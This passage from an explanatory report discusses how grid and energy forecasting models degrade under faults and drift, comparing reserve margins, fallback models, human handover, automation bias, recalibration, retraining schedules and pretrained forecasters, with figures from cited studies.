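5. Undo one fault and score the model again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

The weighting alone can give a poor estimate of a model's accuracy. In a test on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, the weighting estimated the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) to within 0.01 when users' behaviour had changed. When a fault had set half the users' recorded activity to zero, the estimate was off by 0.16, whereas assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of 0.09. Reproducing both kinds of change generally gave the best estimates. For predictions of trip duration with missing data, it cut the error to about a third of what weighting alone gave.

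Leest and colleagues also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring and five faults. In week 6, one fault affected a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little, so the share of users affected is a poor guide to a fault's urgency. In week 8, the method missed a sharp loss of accuracy that coincided with a near doubling of cancellations. The cause is unknown, but it may have been a concept shift, which the method would miss because it assumes that old outcomes still apply. The researchers also mostly assumed that engineers had already identified the faults, which is often the hard part.

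### Reserve and safety margins

The table lists the possible responses, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Response | Broken sensor or feed | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold more reserve | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Switch to a fallback | Works if the fallback doesn't use the faulty data | Works if the fallback suits the new conditions | Works if the fallback hasn't learned the same outdated relation |
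| Ask a human | Works if the reading is implausible | Works if staff know such conditions | Works if staff know the cause |
| Recalibrate | Hides the fault | Can correct the interval width | Corrects a constant bias |
| Retrain | Teaches the model the fault | Works once there are data from the new conditions | Works once there are enough new outcomes |
| Redesign the inputs | Can add a backup source | Can help the model extrapolate | Works if someone can measure the cause |

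Extra reserve can protect the grid while engineers look for the cause. If errors in the demand forecast are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 400 MW, 930 MW of reserve covers the shortfall 99% of the time. If the model then begins to forecast 300 MW too low, the same reserve is enough only 94% of the time, and adding another 300 MW brings this back to 99%. Unrecorded rooftop solar makes demand forecasts too high, so in that case the operator needs power stations that can reduce their output.

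At one industrial site, safety margins worked better than retraining. In *Bridging the Development–Production Gap in Industrial Energy Management Systems*, Zacharatos, Giannakis and Bachoumis (2026) tested software that forecasts a warehouse's demand, solar output and forklift charging, then schedules its battery and chargers for the next day. They trained the models on eight months of data and tested them on the following 28 months. In the second year, the forklifts' charging pattern changed. The table covers that period. Extra cost is measured against a schedule made with perfect knowledge and includes a penalty for forklifts left uncharged.

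| Method | Average error of forklift forecast | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never updated | 21.0 kWh | €1,768 |
| Monthly retraining on new and older days | 6.9 kWh | €296 |
| Fixed safety margins, no retraining | 19.2 kWh | €120 |

The margins came from errors in the original data, and nobody updated them. The forecasts stayed poor, but the schedule set aside enough energy for the forklifts.

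Retraining could improve forecasts while schedules became more expensive. When the warehouse's general demand changed later, Zacharatos and colleagues found that retraining one version of the software cut its error from 174 to 113 kWh for demand and from 114 to 34 kW for solar output, but its extra cost rose from €124 to €140 a day. An average error counts all hours equally, but an error costs little unless it affects a critical load, an expensive hour or an equipment limit. Margins were cheap here because the forklifts used only 7 to 10% as much energy as the rest of the site. A grid operator would pay far more to protect itself against errors in total demand.

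### Switching to a fallback

Switching to a simpler model after an alarm can make forecasts worse if most alarms are false. Suppose the main model's error is 2% in normal hours and 8% in bad ones, while the simpler model's is always 4%. Over the 103 hours with an alarm, the main model's average error is 2.9%, so switching every time would raise it to 4%. Switching helps only if more than one alarm in three is correct, or more than one in five if the harm from an error grows with its square. At the high threshold in the first table, about half the alarms are correct, so an automatic switch would be justified.

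The decision is easier with a surrogate model, because the fallback is the full power-flow calculation. That calculation is always at least as accurate, so a false alarm only adds computing time.

### The human fallback

NERC advises handing over to a human when conditions leave a model's range, but the human has to be ready to take over. Dispatchers can use facts the model lacks, such as a factory closure, so a handover works best when the cause of the change is known. There is little direct evidence from control rooms on how people supervise AI-based decision tools, and most of what exists comes from medicine and aviation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines, as one of the first such tools in a grid control room.

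Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment where 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a much smaller effect in radiography. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall.

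Experts may be less prone to automation bias in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. But expertise may not protect dispatchers, since the experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell by almost half. A dispatcher may also take the absence of an alarm as proof that a forecast is sound, although the alarm in the example misses four bad hours a year.

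People who mostly watch a system also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes how complacency and declining vigilance make it hard to take back control when automation goes wrong. In an air traffic control simulation reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants with less automated help were faster to resolve conflicts the automation had missed. Staff also get less practice when the model is more reliable. A dispatcher who works one shift in five would see about three of the 16 correct alarms in a year.

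Handover to staff tends to come at the hardest moment because the conditions that push a model out of its domain also cause other problems. A severe storm can bring unfamiliar demand, broken equipment and missing data within the same hour. During Winter Storm Elliott, power stations in PJM's territory failed while demand exceeded the forecast. Staff who regularly make their own forecasts on ordinary days would probably be better prepared. Making them before seeing the model's forecast may also reduce automation bias.

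### Recalibrating and retraining

Recalibration corrects a model's output without changing the model. Engineers might subtract the average of recent residuals or widen the prediction intervals. If daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 400 MW, 16 days are enough to estimate a constant bias to within about 100 MW. But applying the same correction to every hour would fail after a boom in rooftop solar, because the bias is large at noon on clear days and zero at night.

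A retrained model can learn such a pattern, and engineers can retrain on a schedule or after an alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 runs, with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model took effect. The table shows average accuracy after drift began in artificial data, for a classifier that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| When the model retrains | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
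|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors exceed a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test detects a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error limit wasted 66 to 77% of its retrainings on noise before the drift began. The statistical test retrained too few times, using only 30% of its retrainings under gradual drift. Alarms did better only under recurring drift, and that difference could be due to chance. When the classifier also learned from every new outcome, the choice of policy made almost no difference. This supports continuous updating, but Dasari used a simple linear classifier and assumed that every outcome arrived immediately, which is not true of a day-ahead forecast.

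Retraining only after an alarm can save work in quiet periods. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which forecasts the load on computers, this approach halved the number of retrainings compared with a monthly schedule and improved accuracy on several machines. But detectors use energy too, and *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that some used more than periodic retraining did.

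In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) trained eight forecasting set-ups on 2020 data from a growing district heating network in Munich, then retrained them after each drift alarm. Compared with never retraining, this cut the average error by 4.4% in 2021 and 18.4% in 2024. Two of the eight set-ups became less accurate after retraining. The detector signalled 149 changes over the four years, or one every ten days on average, so retraining on a fixed schedule might have worked just as well.

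### Short memories and rare cold

The length of the training window determines how fast a model adapts and which past events drop out of its training data. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that rooftop solar grows by 25% a year and now produces 1.4 GW at noon on a clear day. Suppose also that severe cold snaps occur at random, once every two years on average. The table shows the error of a newly trained model with no data on solar capacity, and the chance, on a randomly chosen day, that its training data include a cold snap.

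| Training window | Over-forecast at a clear noon | Chance of including a cold snap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.004 GW | 1% |
| 1 year | 0.15 GW | 39% |
| 3 years | 0.38 GW | 78% |
| 10 years | 0.84 GW | 99% |

No training window is good at both keeping cold snaps and dropping outdated solar levels. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) retrains every month on all earlier data except the latest month, which it uses for validation. This keeps the cold snaps but also the outdated solar levels. Another approach, called replay, mixes a sample of old days into each update.

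A study by He and colleagues tested how much models forget under different update methods, using 23 months of data from 95 generators, consumers and groups of consumers. They trained models on the first 104 days, updated them for about 570 days and tested them on the last month. With replay of artificial past data, the error on the first 104 days rose by 34%. With a method that only discourages changes to important parts of the network, it roughly tripled. Yet the second method predicted the final month slightly better, with an average error of 0.140 against 0.152, measured relative to each unit's capacity or peak. Old knowledge seems to have hurt predictions after the relation between weather and power changed. But the difference was small compared with the variation between units, and a single test month can't show how much forgetting would hurt predictions when rare weather returns.

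### Pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecaster is trained on many other datasets and adapts to a new network using its recent history, with no further training. Spoek and colleagues tested Chronos-2, which was trained on real and artificial time series, and TabPFN-TS, which uses a model trained only on artificial tables. Each received the previous 12 weeks of heat demand and temperature and forecast the next 24 hours. The table gives the typical error in 2024 as a share of average demand.

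| Forecaster | Munich | Flensburg |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| Best model trained on the network's 2023 data | 14.6% | 10.7% |

In Munich, the lead of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 over models left unchanged since 2020 grew every year, while their lead over models retrained after alarms stayed fairly stable. Using recent history as input thus provided much of the benefit of retraining. These tests used the actual temperature for the day ahead. In a separate test with forecast temperatures, errors rose by 7% for TabPFN-TS and 10% for Chronos-2.

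A full year of history was no better than 12 weeks. Replacing the older six of those weeks with the same season from the previous year raised TabPFN-TS's error in selected weeks from 11.7% to 12.7%, because the network had grown and the older data described a smaller system. A 12-week history will often contain no severe cold, and the model then has to rely on its pretraining. The study covers heat demand in two German cities and doesn't test that situation separately for electricity.

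### Redesigning the inputs

Adding a missing variable takes the most work, because someone has to find the cause, collect the data and approve a new model. It is also the most lasting repair for a concept shift. A model that receives current rooftop capacity no longer needs retraining every few months to capture its effect, and its training data can include old cold snaps without biasing forecasts toward old solar levels.

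If nobody records the variable, software may be able to infer it. *An Adaptive Framework for Robust Energy Forecasting under Concept Drift* (Marcato, Santecchia and colleagues, 2026) adds a second layer to a fixed forecasting model. This layer keeps learning and supplies the fixed model with extra inputs. It inferred changes in available capacity in forecasts of nuclear generation, and corrected errors in the weather forecast in day-ahead solar forecasts. The combination cut the root-mean-square error by up to 10% compared with single-layer models and remained accurate for several years without retraining. However, the second layer needs recent outcomes, so it would adapt slowly for a model that ranks transformers by failure risk.
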